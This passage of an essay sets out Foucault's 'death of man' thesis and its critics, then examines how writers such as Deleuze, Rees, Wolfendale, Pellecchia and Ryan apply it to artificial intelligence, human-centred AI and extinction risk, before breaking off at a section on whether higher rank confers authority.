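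Han-Pile calls this a "paradox of retrospection" and resolves it by separating two kinds of determination. A cause produces its effect and cannot come after it. An epistemic condition, such as time in Kant's theory, is one an object must meet for people to know it, and it does not produce anything. Kant kept the two apart, but many of his successors, on Foucault's account, treated facts about human beings as both causes and epistemic conditions. Life, labour and language therefore became what Foucault calls "quasi-transcendentals", topics of research that thinkers also treat as foundations for research. Balibar (2015) later re-examined the term in *Quasi-Transcendentals*.

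Foucault finds the confusion in philosophers who disagree about almost everything else. Auguste Comte, the founder of positivism, wanted the facts about human development to show which theories were true. Karl Marx expected history to end the illusions that class society creates, and his theory anticipated the truth that would then emerge. Phenomenologists, who describe experience as people live it, tried to avoid both approaches by starting with the experiencing body. Foucault thinks they only did the same thing more carefully, because they too needed lived experience to be both a fact to describe and the basis of all facts.

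### The unthought and the lost beginning

Man has a similar double relation to what he does not think. A modern speaker who says "I think" uses a language that formed over thousands of years without her, and she cannot survey all the meanings it carries. For Foucault, "I think" therefore no longer leads straight to "I am", as it did for Descartes. He calls the background she cannot survey the "unthought". Arthur Schopenhauer described it as the unconscious, and Marx as alienated man. Modern thinkers feel obliged to uncover it, as when a psychoanalyst helps a patient put a wish into words. The work never ends, because the patient's next sentence also relies on a background.

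The remaining double concerns origins. Eighteenth-century writers imagined simple beginnings, such as a first act of barter between two people. Later historians kept finding something earlier. A child's first word belongs to an ancient language, and the first people to speak were already descended from animals that called to one another. Human beings therefore never reach their own beginning. Yet events count as past only for someone who experiences time, so time also seems to originate in man. Foucault thinks this is why modern philosophers kept promising a return to the origin. Hegel and Marx expected history to complete a circle, while for the poet Friedrich Hölderlin and for Heidegger, the origin moved further away as people approached it.

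### Why the figure is unstable

Kant wrote that reading David Hume woke him from a "dogmatic slumber". Foucault thinks philosophers then fell asleep again, into what he calls the anthropological sleep. "Anthropology" here means the habit of answering philosophical questions with truths about man, not the study of other societies. Kant encouraged this habit in his lectures on logic, where he said that three questions, about what I can know, what I must do and what I may hope, all depend on a fourth, "What is man?" This sleep is hard to detect because it feels like being awake. Each discovery about the brain or the economy seems to bring the foundations of knowledge a little closer, so there is always more work to do.

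The figure is unstable partly because neither of its roles can securely support the other, so philosophers keep switching between them. Foucault also thought that the newest research did not rely on it. Psychoanalysts study the unconscious, ethnologists the rules of a culture, and linguists the structure of a language, all without needing a general concept of man. A linguist can describe which sounds Finnish distinguishes without a view of human nature. Borrowing a phrase from the anthropologist Claude Lévi-Strauss, Foucault says that such disciplines "dissolve man".

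His last reason is more speculative. In the classical age, language seemed a single transparent medium. Around 1800 it broke up into an object for philologists, a problem for logicians and a material for poets, and man appeared at the same moment. By the 1960s, writers and scholars in many fields were again preoccupied with language. Foucault asks whether man, who emerged when language broke up, might vanish if it became unified again. But he has only one earlier case to go on, and the timing may have been a coincidence.

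### What the face in the sand predicts

On the final page of *The Order of Things*, Foucault writes that if the arrangement that produced man were to crumble, one could wager that man would vanish "like a face drawn in sand at the edge of the sea". The tide erases the face but leaves the sand, so the image does not predict human extinction. Human beings lived, worked and spoke before anyone thought of them as "man", and they could go on doing so afterwards.

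Foucault's claim is also conditional on an event that he says he can only sense is possible, without knowing what form it would take or what would follow. Just before the conclusion, he says that his remarks about language and man are at most questions that nobody can yet answer.

Foucault is less careful elsewhere. A few pages earlier he says that the state of philosophy and literature proves "no doubt" that man is disappearing, and in the previous chapter he says that people can now think only in the void man has left. Readers therefore had some reason to think he was announcing a fact.

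### How the doublet differs from nature and norms

Like man in Foucault's doublet, the pupil who writes that 7 + 5 = 13 has two roles. She is a natural creature whose answer had causes, and she is subject to a standard that makes the answer wrong. In both cases, it is hard to derive one role from the other. Feser's objection that causes cannot establish that an inference is reasonable resembles Foucault's objection that facts about man cannot ground all knowledge.

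But conditions of knowledge are not norms of conduct, which people can break. The pupil can get the sum wrong, and then her teacher can correct her. Nobody can break Kant's rule that people perceive objects in space, because on his theory no experience would count as breaking it, so it makes no sense to demand that people obey it or to excuse them for failing. The doublet also contains no ranking, since being a condition of knowledge does not make something worth more than what it allows people to know.

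The two contrasts are closest in Kant's account of judgment. Someone who takes a distant shape for a dog applies a concept, and she can apply it wrongly. Brandom credits Kant with the insight that people are responsible for their judgments much as they are for their actions. Han-Pile suggests a further link, because choosing between principles of action also requires judgment, and so the same awareness of oneself as a thinker. On this reading the knowing subject is bound by norms after all, but showing this requires an argument that the doublet alone does not supply.

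Foucault wrote that modern thought has never managed to propose a morality, because its only imperative is to keep uncovering the unthought. Even if that is a fair account of modern philosophy, it does not show that promises aren't binding on the people who make them. He is criticizing the attempt to base knowledge on the truth about man, and a person can abandon that attempt and still be bound by reasons.

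Whether naturalists such as Millikan, who explains standards by the history of what worked, have fallen into the anthropological sleep depends on what they want from the explanation. An optician uses her own eyes to find out how eyes work, and she can discover their faults and correct for them. She cannot prove to a sceptic that eyes are ever reliable, but she may not be trying to. The circle that Foucault describes is vicious for a philosopher who wants an ultimate guarantee of knowledge, but it does much less harm to a naturalist who has given up looking for one.

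### Other announcements of the end

Foucault credits Friedrich Nietzsche with being the first to see the end of man. In *The Gay Science* (1882), Nietzsche has a madman run into a marketplace and tell the unbelievers that God is dead and that they have killed him. Many nineteenth-century thinkers concluded that man should replace God as the source of meaning and truth. Foucault thinks the deaths of God and man are linked, because man had defined himself as the one who killed God and had to answer for his own finitude. Nietzsche's Zarathustra also teaches that people should give way to the superman. Foucault treats this promise mainly as the end of a way of thinking and says little about what beings might come next.

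Alexandre Kojève, a Russian-born philosopher, gave French intellectuals a different version of the death of man in his lectures on Hegel in Paris in the 1930s. He held that people became human by fighting for recognition and by transforming nature through work. Once everyone lived in a state whose citizens recognised one another as equals, they would have nothing left to fight for and history would end. In a note to the published lectures, he wrote that man "properly so-called" would then disappear while the species lived on as contented animals. Wars would stop, but art, love and play could continue. He later changed his mind, partly after a visit to Japan, where elaborate rituals such as the tea ceremony suggested to him that people could stay human out of pure snobbery. Unlike Foucault's man, who never had a goal to reach, Kojève's disappears because he has achieved his.

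Heidegger wrote his *Letter on Humanism* (1947) after Sartre had declared that existentialism was a humanism. He objected that all humanists assume they already know what man is, usually a rational animal, and so fail to ask what it means for anything to be. He thought humanists placed man too low. He wrote that people were the shepherds of being, not the lords of beings, and that their task was to let things show themselves. Foucault also distrusted definitions of man but gave human beings no special task.

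In *For Marx* (1965), the French Marxist Louis Althusser argued that Marx had dropped the idea of a human essence in 1845 and begun to explain history by economic structures. A kind factory owner who raises wages far above those of his rivals, for example, may go bankrupt and be replaced by a harder man. Althusser therefore described individuals as "bearers" of positions that the structure creates. He called this way of explaining society theoretical antihumanism, but accepted that humanist slogans could still be useful in politics. Foucault agreed with Althusser only in part. As Han-Pile notes, Foucault denied that causal determination alone explains historical development.

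Jacques Derrida used Foucault's sentence about man's recent invention as an epigraph to his 1968 lecture "The Ends of Man". He noted that "end" can mean a finish or a goal. Kojève's story uses both meanings, since man disappears when he reaches his goal, so it is still a story about human fulfilment. Derrida found traces of this pattern even in Heidegger, whose critique of humanism still concerned what is proper to man. He also warned that thinkers who claim to have stepped outside humanism may still be using its concepts. That warning applies to Foucault, who wanted to wake philosophy from its sleep and return it to its true work.

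### Sartre on history that people make

In a 1966 interview about the book, Jean-Paul Sartre complained that Foucault had replaced the cinema with a magic lantern, which projects one still picture after another. The reader sees the Renaissance, the classical age and the modern age, but not how people turned one into the next. Sartre accepted that structures shape people. A miner's son may grow up expecting to work in the pit. But he can also organise a strike, and for Sartre a subject exists wherever someone tries to go beyond the situation he was given.

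Roger Garaudy, another French Marxist, asked how man could be so recent when Augustine had written the *Confessions* and Greek theologians had developed the idea of the person many centuries before Kant. Han-Pile argues that both critics misread Foucault. Garaudy took "man" to mean a person with dignity and rights, and Sartre took it to mean a free consciousness that no fact about it can define. Foucault meant a structure of knowledge in which man is both the knower and the known. She adds that Foucault was partly to blame for the confusion because he used the same word for the structure and for human beings.

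Her defence answers Garaudy better than it answers Sartre, whose complaint that Foucault leaves out the transitions between epistemes still holds. Foucault had admitted that he could not explain why epistemes change. He could legitimately describe a change before explaining it, as a geologist can establish that two layers of rock differ before she knows why the lower one stopped forming. But without an explanation, he could not claim to have shown that human action played no part in the change.

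In *The Archaeology of Knowledge*, Foucault (1969) countered his critics by pointing out that historians in several fields had already turned from continuities to breaks. He suspected that people who insisted on continuous history wanted to protect the idea of a sovereign subject who would one day recover everything time had taken from it. That may have been true of some of his critics, but a suspicion about their motives does not explain how one episteme gives way to another.

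### Merquior on the historical record

In *Foucault*, the Brazilian essayist and diplomat Merquior (1985) gathers historical evidence against such sharp breaks. His general objection is that epistemes are too uniform. Foucault's account of the Renaissance, with its walnuts and hidden signs, relies heavily on writers interested in magic and leaves little room for scholars who edited texts critically or for astronomers such as Copernicus, who argued from mathematics. Some ideas also crossed the supposed boundaries. The grammarians of Port-Royal, whom Foucault treats as models of classical thought, learned from a Spanish work on Latin grammar published in 1587, well before the break.

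Foucault had a partial answer. He said that his study was "regional": it compared three fields and did not try to describe a whole century, so a gap in astronomy does not refute it. He also expected scholars within an episteme to disagree. The evidence from grammar is harder to dismiss, because grammar is one of his three fields.

If Merquior is right, the figure of man probably took shape gradually and would also change gradually, rather than disappear like a drawing washed away by one wave. The analysis of the doublet would still hold, because it concerns a confusion in philosophy after Kant. A reader can test it by following the arguments of Comte or the phenomenologists, without knowing what physicians believed in the sixteenth century.

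### Habermas on criticism without norms

The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas raised a different objection in *The Philosophical Discourse of Modernity* (1985), aimed mainly at Foucault's later books on power. In *Discipline and Punish* (1975), Foucault describes how prisons, schools and barracks trained people by watching and ranking them, and he suggests that humane ideals helped this system work. His descriptions make readers want to resist, but Habermas, drawing on the American philosopher Nancy Fraser, asks why anyone should resist rather than submit. If every standard is a product of power, so is Foucault's own, and he has no grounds for siding with the prisoner over the guard.

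Han-Pile finds a similar tension in the earlier work. Foucault claimed to study European culture as neutrally as an ethnographer studies a foreign one. Yet in interviews he called humanism the heaviest inheritance from the nineteenth century and said it was time to get rid of it, which goes beyond neutrally describing its end.

In a reply to Habermas, she points out that he assumes either norms have a universal foundation or all standpoints are equally good. This is a false choice, because a prisoner can object to solitary confinement on the grounds that it destroys people's minds, which is a good reason even if neither he nor his guard has a theory of where reasons come from. Foucault could therefore criticise prisons without contradicting himself, but he would still have to say openly which reasons he accepted, which he was often reluctant to do.

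### What Han-Pile thinks is missing

Han-Pile defends Foucault against misreadings but concludes that he had no decisive argument against humanism. He shows that philosophers after Kant often confused facts about human beings with conditions of knowledge, but not that they had to. A careful humanist could keep the two apart, and Han-Pile reads Sartre's early work as an attempt to do so, since it describes consciousness as having no fixed content that a science could discover.

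Foucault also does not connect "man" to the human beings whom humanists defend. When humanists speak of man, they usually mean that people have dignity or are free, and few are thinking of the doublet. Han-Pile sketches how Foucault might have traced their ideas back to the doublet, for instance through Kant's theory of freedom, but he never did so. Unless someone completes that argument, a person can accept everything Foucault says about the doublet and still believe in human dignity.

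Han-Pile finds Foucault's prediction circular. He treats the decline of humanist ideas as evidence that the modern episteme is ending, and the end of the episteme as a reason to expect humanist ideas to decline. The prediction also repeats the mistake he diagnosed, because if events in the world can end an episteme, facts are again determining the conditions of knowledge. She remarks that "man" may therefore last longer than Foucault expected.

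### Foucault's later position

Foucault came to agree that he had overstated the prediction. In a 1978 conversation with the Italian journalist Duccio Trombadori, he said he had been wrong to present the death of man as something happening in the present age. He had conflated two points. The first, a fairly limited one, was that the human sciences had promised to discover man's essence and had not found it. The second was that people had never stopped changing what they were, and that this process had no final form called "man". Taken in this second sense, the death of man is a refusal to use any account of human nature to dictate what people must become, rather than an event that can be dated.

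He also gave freedom a larger place. He now distinguished power from violence, arguing that power can be exercised only over people who can resist. A teacher who persuades a pupil to sit still uses power, but one who ties her to the chair does not. As Han-Pile explains, Foucault still rejected the idea of a subject that comes before history and grounds all knowledge. He thought people form themselves through practices they find in their culture, such as confession or keeping a diary, and can alter these practices. He told an interviewer that humanism frightened him because it presents one form of ethics as the model for every kind of freedom.

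In "What Is Enlightenment?" (1984), Foucault separated humanism from the Enlightenment, which many of his critics had accused him of attacking. He thought the word "humanism" was too elastic to guide anyone, since Christians, Marxists, existentialists and Stalinists had all called themselves humanists. Drawing on a short essay Kant published in 1784, he described the Enlightenment as an attitude of questioning the limits that people take for granted. Kant had asked which limits knowledge must not cross, but Foucault wanted to ask which supposedly necessary limits people could do without. This brought him closer to Habermas, although he still offered no universal test for deciding which limits should be abandoned.

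Han-Pile notes that Foucault's later view resembles a kind of humanism he hardly ever discussed. In 1486 the Italian philosopher Giovanni Pico della Mirandola imagined God telling Adam that he had no fixed place or form and could shape himself as he chose. But Pico still ranked beings, so Adam could sink towards the beasts or rise towards the angels, and Pico had no doubt that he should rise. Foucault kept the freedom to change but gave up the ranking, which left him no basis for calling one change higher than another.

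## The "death of man" applied to artificial intelligence

*The Order of Things* is about biology, economics and language, and Foucault did not extend its thesis to computers there. The French philosopher Gilles Deleuze did so in 1986, in "On the Death of Man and Superman", the appendix to his book *Foucault*. Writers on AI have since used the phrase "death of man", or arguments much like Foucault's, for very different purposes.

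### Deleuze on silicon

Deleuze starts from human abilities such as imagining, remembering and wanting, which he calls forces. The form they produce depends on what they combine with, so they do not produce the figure of man by themselves. Classical thinkers related them to the infinite, as Descartes did when he measured his own mind against God's, and this produced the form of God. Nineteenth-century thinkers related them to life, labour and language, which limit people, and this produced the form of man. Deleuze asks what form will follow when these abilities combine with newer forces.

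Deleuze's candidates are silicon, the genetic code and modern literature that breaks the rules of grammar. In each, a small number of parts yields a practically unlimited number of combinations. Four chemical bases can specify an oak or an owl, and two-position switches on a chip can store a song or a tax return. Foucault had suggested that man might vanish if language, which fragmented around 1800, became unified again. Deleuze thought that life had already done so in molecular biology, and labour in computers.

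Deleuze calls the new form the superman, after Nietzsche. The superman is what people become when their abilities combine with silicon, not a machine that replaces them. He says that this would be much less than the disappearance of living people and much more than a change of concept. He hopes that the new form will be no worse than God or man, but gives no reason to expect this.

His remark separates three events that the phrase "death of man" can suggest. A concept ends when people stop describing themselves in a certain way. A way of life changes when they work, mourn or make decisions differently. Extinction means that nobody is left. Each can happen without the others, so an argument for one is not by itself an argument for another. European doctors stopped explaining temperament by the four humours, but their patients' temperaments did not change. An asteroid could kill everyone without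 first changing anybody's idea of what a person is. The evidence also differs, since a historian can trace the end of a concept in old textbooks, while a sociologist has to observe how people live.

### Rees on machines with words

*Non-Human Words* (Rees, 2022) argues that one concept of the human is already ending. Tobias Rees, a philosopher who works with AI engineers, was writing about GPT-3, a language model OpenAI released in 2020 that later models have far surpassed. He argues that since the seventeenth century Europeans have seen themselves as the only talking things in a world of mute ones. Descartes wrote that even the dullest person can put words together to express a thought, whereas a magpie can only pronounce them. But GPT-3 could write stories, translate and answer questions. Rees concludes that if a machine has words too, the line between humans and everything else no longer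 holds, and "the epoch of the human" is over.

The linguist Emily Bender denies that GPT-3 has language in the full sense. Like Haselager, she argues that such systems process the form of words without access to their meaning, which she defines as a relation between that form and something outside language. She and her colleagues called them "stochastic parrots", because they string words together by probability.

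Rees replies that Bender's view of language is little more than a century old. Ancient and medieval thinkers believed that language came from divine reason and revealed the order of things. Thomas Hobbes and René Descartes treated it as a human tool for naming things and organising knowledge. The German philosopher Ernst Cassirer put meaning at the centre in the early twentieth century, when he described human beings as creatures who invent symbols in a world that has no meaning of its own.

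GPT-3 fits a different view, which the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure proposed at about the same time as Cassirer. Saussure treated language as a system of relations between signs, which a linguist can study without asking what any speaker intends. GPT-3 represents words as numbers and calculates which word is likely to come next. Rees thinks its engineers have in effect tested Saussure's idea by building a machine that works this way. On this view, human language is one system of signs among others, such as the clicks of sperm whales and the signals that pass between trees and fungi.

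The history is useful, but the age of an idea has little bearing on whether it is true. Scientists have known only since the nineteenth century that bacteria cause cholera, but contaminated water made people ill long before that. Rees also has to assume that Saussure's view captures all of language before he can say that GPT-3 has language, and Bender disputes that assumption. GPT-3's fluency does not settle their disagreement, because both can expect a system that has learned the patterns of text to produce convincing text.

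Rees has a better case against Descartes, who accepted that a machine might utter words but denied that it could ever arrange them into fitting replies to whatever people said to it. Chatbots now do this routinely. Anyone who still wants to distinguish humans by their language needs a more demanding criterion, such as Brandom's, which requires speakers to take responsibility for what they claim.

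The concept that Rees says is ending is not Foucault's "man". Rees's concept began with Descartes, whom Foucault placed in the classical age, before "man" existed. Rees mentions Foucault only as one of the thinkers who extended Saussure's approach to other subjects. Unlike Foucault, Rees names a cause for the change, crediting companies such as OpenAI and Google, which he calls philosophical laboratories.

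Besides this conceptual change, Rees predicts a change in how people think and live in *Why AI Is A Philosophical Rupture*, an interview with the magazine Noema. He compares AI to writing. Homer had no general word for the mind, and several scholars believe that writing helped the Greeks develop one. AI might likewise allow people to think thoughts that nobody could have had before, until no one could say where the human mind ended and the machine began. Rees calls this symbiosis, a term he takes from the computer scientist Joseph Licklider, who illustrated it in 1960 with the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it.

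Ending an old distinction between humans and machines would not bring about symbiosis, and symbiosis might not be welcome. Rees says he does not mean that people should hand over their thinking until they can barely decide for themselves. But he defines symbiosis as a relation in which one organism cannot survive without the other, and Licklider's fig tree cannot reproduce if its insect dies out. A person who depended on an AI system in this way would be at the mercy of whoever could switch it off or double its price.

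### Wolfendale on reason without the animal

If language no longer sets people apart, those who want to keep some of humanism have to decide which part to keep. The British philosopher Wolfendale, in *The Reformatting of Homo Sapiens*, would keep reason. Europeans long defined man as the rational animal, and Wolfendale thinks the two halves of this definition are separating. He interprets the death of man as the moment when people's understanding of who they should be has to confront the scientific account of what they are. Posthumanists such as Rosi Braidotti respond by no longer privileging reason and by finding agency in animals and even in matter, whereas Wolfendale proposes to free reason from the animal.

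He supports this with a history of how reason could have developed. A plant's roots grow towards water without a map of the soil. Animals with a nervous system combine information from several senses into a model of their surroundings, and some also model themselves, which lets them choose between possible actions. These abilities still suit the problems that shaped their evolution. Tools and signals then let early humans store solutions outside any one brain, copy them and improve them. Once words became tools for many tasks at once, people could also state their assumptions and change them.

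Wolfendale uses the example of weight and mass. Someone who has lifted stones all her life has a good sense of how heavy they are, but that sense developed under the earth's gravity. Physicists define mass by its relation to force and acceleration, so she can use that concept to work out how hard it would be to lift the same stone on the moon. She can do this because she has learned a shared set of rules about what follows from what, not because her brain evolved to do it. Wolfendale compares these rules to a protocol that can run on different computers, and he sees no reason to think that only human bodies can run it.

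On this account, the death of man could be good news, because the capacities people valued in humanity, to answer for their thoughts and actions and to shape themselves, might not depend on belonging to the human species. Wolfendale reaches this conclusion by changing Foucault's claim. He treats the knowing half of the doublet as a matter of norms, which is Brandom's reading of Kant rather than Foucault's.

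Neither Foucault's history nor McDowell's account of upbringing settles whether reason can develop without an animal's needs. A machine that needed nothing might follow every rule of inference and still have no reason to start an argument or to care how it ended.

Wolfendale's argument that there could be other reasoners does not imply that human beings are dispensable. French would survive if everyone in France died, because people elsewhere speak it, but their deaths would be no less of a loss. A successionist, who wants advanced AI to take humanity's place, would need a further argument that other reasoners should exist instead of us.

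### Pellecchia on mortality

Critics of this approach see separating the human from the mortal body as the main danger. In May 2023 the American non-profit Center for AI Safety said in a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Pellecchia (2025), in *The Future of AI*, takes the warning seriously but thinks a way of being human may disappear, rather than the species.

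Pellecchia begins with Cassirer's definition of the human being as the animal that makes symbols, which Rees regards as a product of its time, and adds that this animal knows it will die. Heidegger thought each person must face this knowledge alone, but Pellecchia prefers the philosopher Paul-Louis Landsberg's view that people come to understand their own death through the death of someone they love. The dead also made the words, buildings and customs into which the living are born. Pellecchia therefore treats burial as a model for culture, since a grave gives the living a place to relate to the dead.

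Pellecchia argues that AI replaces the human being, a mortal animal, with a model of it. The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi uses the word "inforg" for a person understood as an informational organism, connected to others by the exchange of data. Pellecchia objects that an inforg has no particular place and could in principle be copied, so it could not die as a person does.

His main example is Jang Ji-sung, who met a virtual reality simulation of her young daughter Nayeon in a park about two years after the girl died. The simulated Nayeon played, told her mother that she was no longer ill, lay down to sleep and turned into a butterfly. The philosopher Patrick Stokes worries that such replicas reduce the dead to a resource for the living and make people seem replaceable. Pellecchia thinks the harm goes deeper. In his view, the ceremony covered up Nayeon's death because the virtual park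 had neither her body nor a gravestone. Andreescu (2025), in *Existence hacked*, similarly worries that the promise of "digital resurrection" gives people an illusory sense of safety.

This example is weak evidence that a way of being human is ending. Jang Ji-sung knew that her daughter was dead, and the simulation ended with a farewell. The ancient Greeks used the same word for a butterfly and the soul, so the scene was full of symbols by Cassirer's standard. Families who scatter ashes at sea have no grave to visit either, but they can still grieve and remember. The worry applies better to a widower who spends every evening talking to a program that imitates his wife and never says goodbye. Researchers could find out how many people do this and whether it helps or harms them.

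Pellecchia says that the human species is not in danger, so he does not confuse the loss of a way of life with extinction when he states his own view. But he confuses the two when he suggests reading the 2023 statement as a description of the disappearance he has in mind. Its signatories compared AI with pandemics and nuclear war, which threaten people's lives. Their warning does not support his argument, which gives no reason to think they are mistaken.

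Pellecchia takes the phrase "death of man" from Philippe Breton, who applied it to cybernetics in 1984, and does not discuss Foucault. But his conception of man is close to Foucault's. Foucault describes a being whose limits make its knowledge possible, much as Pellecchia describes one whose mortality makes it a self. Pellecchia therefore wants to save a conception of man very similar to the one Foucault was content to see disappear.

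### Ryan on putting humans at the centre

Many institutions respond to these worries more simply, by saying that AI should be "human-centred". At least 27 universities have a laboratory or centre for human-centred AI, and the European Union has made it part of its AI policy. In *We're only human after all*, Ryan (2024) examines 20 academic texts on the subject and argues that they rest on assumptions about "the human" that Foucault had already challenged. Ryan limits his argument to the concept of the human, quoting Foucault's statement that he never meant that human beings had disappeared from the planet.

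Supporters of human-centred AI often hope that people will extend their abilities by merging them with AI. Ryan asks who would then count as the human at the centre. If the enhanced person becomes the standard, those who refuse or cannot afford enhancement may seem less than human. He recalls that the Nazis called Jews rats and that the perpetrators of the Rwandan genocide called Tutsis cockroaches. These cases show how dangerous it can be to draw a line between the human and the non-human, but they are not evidence that technology would lead people to draw a similar one.

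Ryan also disputes the claim that humans are not already at the centre. The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman calls for a "second Copernican revolution" that would replace algorithms with people at the centre. The comparison is odd, since Copernicus is famous for moving people out of the centre. Ryan points out that nobody describes their own work as machine-centred, and that according to Foucault the human being has been the central object of knowledge for two centuries.

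This argument rests on a confusion between studying people and serving their interests. The designers of a video app may record how long users watch each clip and use the results to keep them watching late into the night. These designers have put users at the centre of their research without making users' welfare their main concern. Ryan acknowledges in a note that human-centred AI has an ethical purpose while Foucault's book was about knowledge, but he still relies on Foucault to answer the ethical complaint.

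His doubts about human control have a similar weakness. Supporters want people to oversee AI systems to reduce bias, and Ryan finds this inconsistent because the bias comes from people, through the data they supply and the systems they design. But an auditor can catch an accountant's error even though both are human. Effective oversight depends on whether the overseer has the time, information and independence to find mistakes.

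Ryan is more persuasive on classification. By one count, Facebook could sort each of its users by some 52,000 traits. A person who clicks on adverts for payday loans may be put in a category that determines which adverts she sees next, and more supervision would not help if the supervisors accepted the categories. In this respect AI looks like a continuation of the human sciences that produced Foucault's man. Rees sees a break with them, because engineers can train a language model without any theory of human nature. The two are describing different parts of the same industry, since companies that profile their customers still make people into objects of knowledge even if building a model does not require the concept of man.

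Other critics want to change the ideal rather than drop it. In *A Plea for (In)Human-centred AI*, Braun and Meacham (2024) draw on the French philosopher Jean-François Lyotard to argue for a broader view of the human that includes vulnerability and the ability to begin something new. *What Does 'Human-Centred AI' Mean?* (2025) argues that the problem is concealment, because all AI depends on human thought and nobody can put people at the centre while hiding what they contribute. The moderators and data workers whose judgements go into a chatbot are an obvious example of these hidden contributors.

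Some posthumanists believe that the slogan supports human dominance. EuropeNow describes human-centrism as the view that humans should have command over non-human entities, and Global Voices' *On centring the human* (2026) warns that putting humans back at the centre may restore an old hierarchy that determines whose intelligence matters. But designing something around people's needs does not require claiming that they should rule. An architect who plans a playground around children does not put them in command of anyone. Ryan's criticisms therefore apply more to a slogan about design than to the argument that people rightfully have authority over machines.

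### People remade to fit machines

Azaïs thinks that whether machines will replace people is "a false question", because the aim of AI is to make people behave like machines. He draws on the French thinker Jacques Ellul, who described modern technology as a system that develops in its own direction. In his account, researchers first describe intelligence as calculation and build machines that calculate. The machine then becomes the model of intelligence, and employers and governments break human work into tasks that suit machines. People go along with this partly because everyone around them does.

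Azaïs thinks stories about a machine that turns on its makers distract people from what is already happening to them, and he reads the 2023 statement on extinction as one of these stories. He therefore uses a claim about how people live to dismiss a warning about extinction. Pellecchia slides the other way, borrowing such a warning to support a claim about how people live. AI could both harm the way people live and threaten extinction, so neither danger rules out the other.

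*AI and the machinization of humans* (Beerends, Gertz and Aydin, 2026) adds a reason why people might welcome the change. It describes computation replacing thought, art and culture becoming subject to computation, and decisions shifting from active to passive ones that follow statistics. Beerends and colleagues connect these changes with what Nietzsche, Sartre and the psychoanalyst Jacques Lacan wrote about the burdens of existence. Deciding what sort of person to be is hard, and religion once made it easier by offering a fixed account of human nature and a higher power to share the responsibility. They suggest that AI now plays a similar role. For example, a woman who cannot decide whether to leave her job might ask a chatbot and feel relieved when it tells her to stay. They think trying to escape the burdens of existence is undesirable.

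The Greek economist Yanis Varoufakis also expects people to cooperate. In UnHerd's *AI and the false consciousness trap* (2026), he argues that treating chatbots as human gives power to the "techlords" who own them, and that people will enthusiastically consent to their own slavery. These explanations call for different remedies. A trade union or a new law can help people whose employer forces them to work like machines, but people who want relief from having to choose will probably respond to a ban on one chatbot by switching to another.

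Deleuze also became less hopeful. In a short 1990 essay on what he called societies of control, he described a city imagined by his collaborator Félix Guattari, where each resident's electronic card opens the barriers between streets. The card might work in the morning and fail in the afternoon, and the important part was the computer that tracked everyone's position. The combination of people and silicon that he had called the superman four years earlier could evidently take this form too.

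The machinization of people predates AI. The American historian Lewis Mumford, whom Beerends and colleagues use for their historical background, described the labour forces that built the pyramids as a machine made of human parts. To show that AI is making people more machine-like, a researcher would have to compare similar workers or students with and without it, and decide what to measure. Automatic behaviour alone would be a poor sign, because a pianist who practises scales until her fingers move without thought has more freedom when she performs. A better sign would be that people stopped asking whether there was a good reason for what they were doing, or could no longer get an answer.

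If that happened widely, it would affect step 3 of the argument for human dominance, which is that people answer to norms and machines do not. The difference could shrink in practice without any machine improving, because people had stopped asking for reasons and giving them. They would still have the ability to do so, but an ability that nobody uses is a weak basis for claiming high rank.

Rees would answer that these critics are defending a distinction that no longer holds. He thinks anyone who puts art and thought on one side and AI on the other reproduces the world they mean to criticize. But a worker who objects that her job leaves no room for judgement need not have any view about the difference between humans and machines.

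### Who benefits from decentering the human

The humanities may have helped create this situation. In 2026 the website Arts & Letters Daily introduced an article with the words *The humanities spent decades decentering the human*, which Philosophy News also used as a heading, and added that "Big Tech" was now doing it better. To decenter the human is to stop treating human beings as the measure of everything else. Scholars influenced by Foucault and Derrida did this mainly to criticize hierarchies of sex, race and species. The complaint is that technology companies can now use the same idea to make their products look like equals and anyone who objects look old-fashioned.

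This is doubtful as a causal claim. The cyberneticians in Dupuy's history were describing people as machines two decades before *The Order of Things*, without drawing on literary theory. Cybernetics also had some influence on structuralism, since several structuralists took an interest in it.

The complaint is stronger as a claim about how the idea is used. Cybernetic Forests' *Searching for Posthumanist AI* is sceptical of AI enthusiasts who call it arrogant to value human culture above machine intelligence. A language model speaks human languages and tells human stories because engineers trained it on them, so admiring it is a poor way to look beyond humanity. Birds, fish and mushrooms are much less like us. The essay still supports posthumanism, but as a way of moving people out of the centre without replacing them. A farmer who leaves part of a field to the skylarks makes room for another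 form of life, but giving the field to a data centre benefits the people who own the centre.

In a presentation on dehumanization in AI, Bender (2026) calls "AI" a marketing term rather than the name of a coherent set of technologies, and urges humanities scholars to resist calls to use AI in their teaching and research. She also wants them to convey vividly what they do and what it is like to live with a particular identity and in relation to others. This is compatible with much of the earlier criticism of humanism, since a scholar can reject European men as the model for humanity without accepting a chatbot as a colleague.

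An argument is not false just because a company profits from it, but the profit is a good reason to check which claim the company is making. The idea that people are not the only beings that matter is old and plausible. The further claim that the company's product matters as people do needs evidence about the product, which decentering humans cannot provide.

### Kirsch and the missing artist

In *The Revolt Against Humanity* (2023), the book that Pasquale reviewed, the American critic Adam Kirsch discusses environmental thinkers who would accept a world without people and transhumanists who hope that technology will produce something better than people. He argues against treating such futures as another change in our self-understanding, because all talk of a changing image of humanity assumes that there will be human beings to redraw it. Somebody can draw a new face in the sand after the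 tide erases Foucault's, but not if humanity is extinct.

The end of a concept and the end of the species are therefore different kinds of event, not different degrees of the same one. Someone who finds Foucault's prediction liberating has no reason to be calm about extinction, because the freedom he promised was the freedom to become something else. Fear of extinction is also no reason to defend the doublet, since people fled from the plague centuries before 1800, when on Foucault's account the doublet did not yet exist.

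An admirer of Wolfendale might reply that machines could form the new idea of humanity. If they could reason, they might study human beings as archaeologists study the Etruscans, and describe them better than people ever did. They might also develop an image of themselves and call it "we". But human beings would not have changed their idea of themselves in either case, because they would be dead and the machines' "we" would refer to somebody else. Kirsch's point shows that nobody can make extinction more acceptable by describing it as the next stage in the history of an idea. It does not prove that such a future would be bad, which depends on what human lives are worth and what the machines' existence would be like.

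There may still be a causal connection. If people came to think that human beings deserved no special concern, they might take fewer precautions to protect them. Pasquale fears something like this when he writes of a posthumanist consensus. But most people who want their children to survive have never relied on a theory of man, so a change of fashion among philosophers may have little effect on them. The beliefs of the much smaller number who build and finance advanced machines would matter more, and those would have to be studied through interviews and company records rather than through *The Order of Things*.

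## Whether a higher rank gives a right to rule

Even if people outrank machines, the argument for human dominance still depends on a second claim, that whatever ranks higher has rightful authority over whatever ranks lower. By the same principle, a machine would have authority over people if it ever outranked them. Some who build or promote advanced AI would welcome such an outcome.

### Knowing better and being in charge

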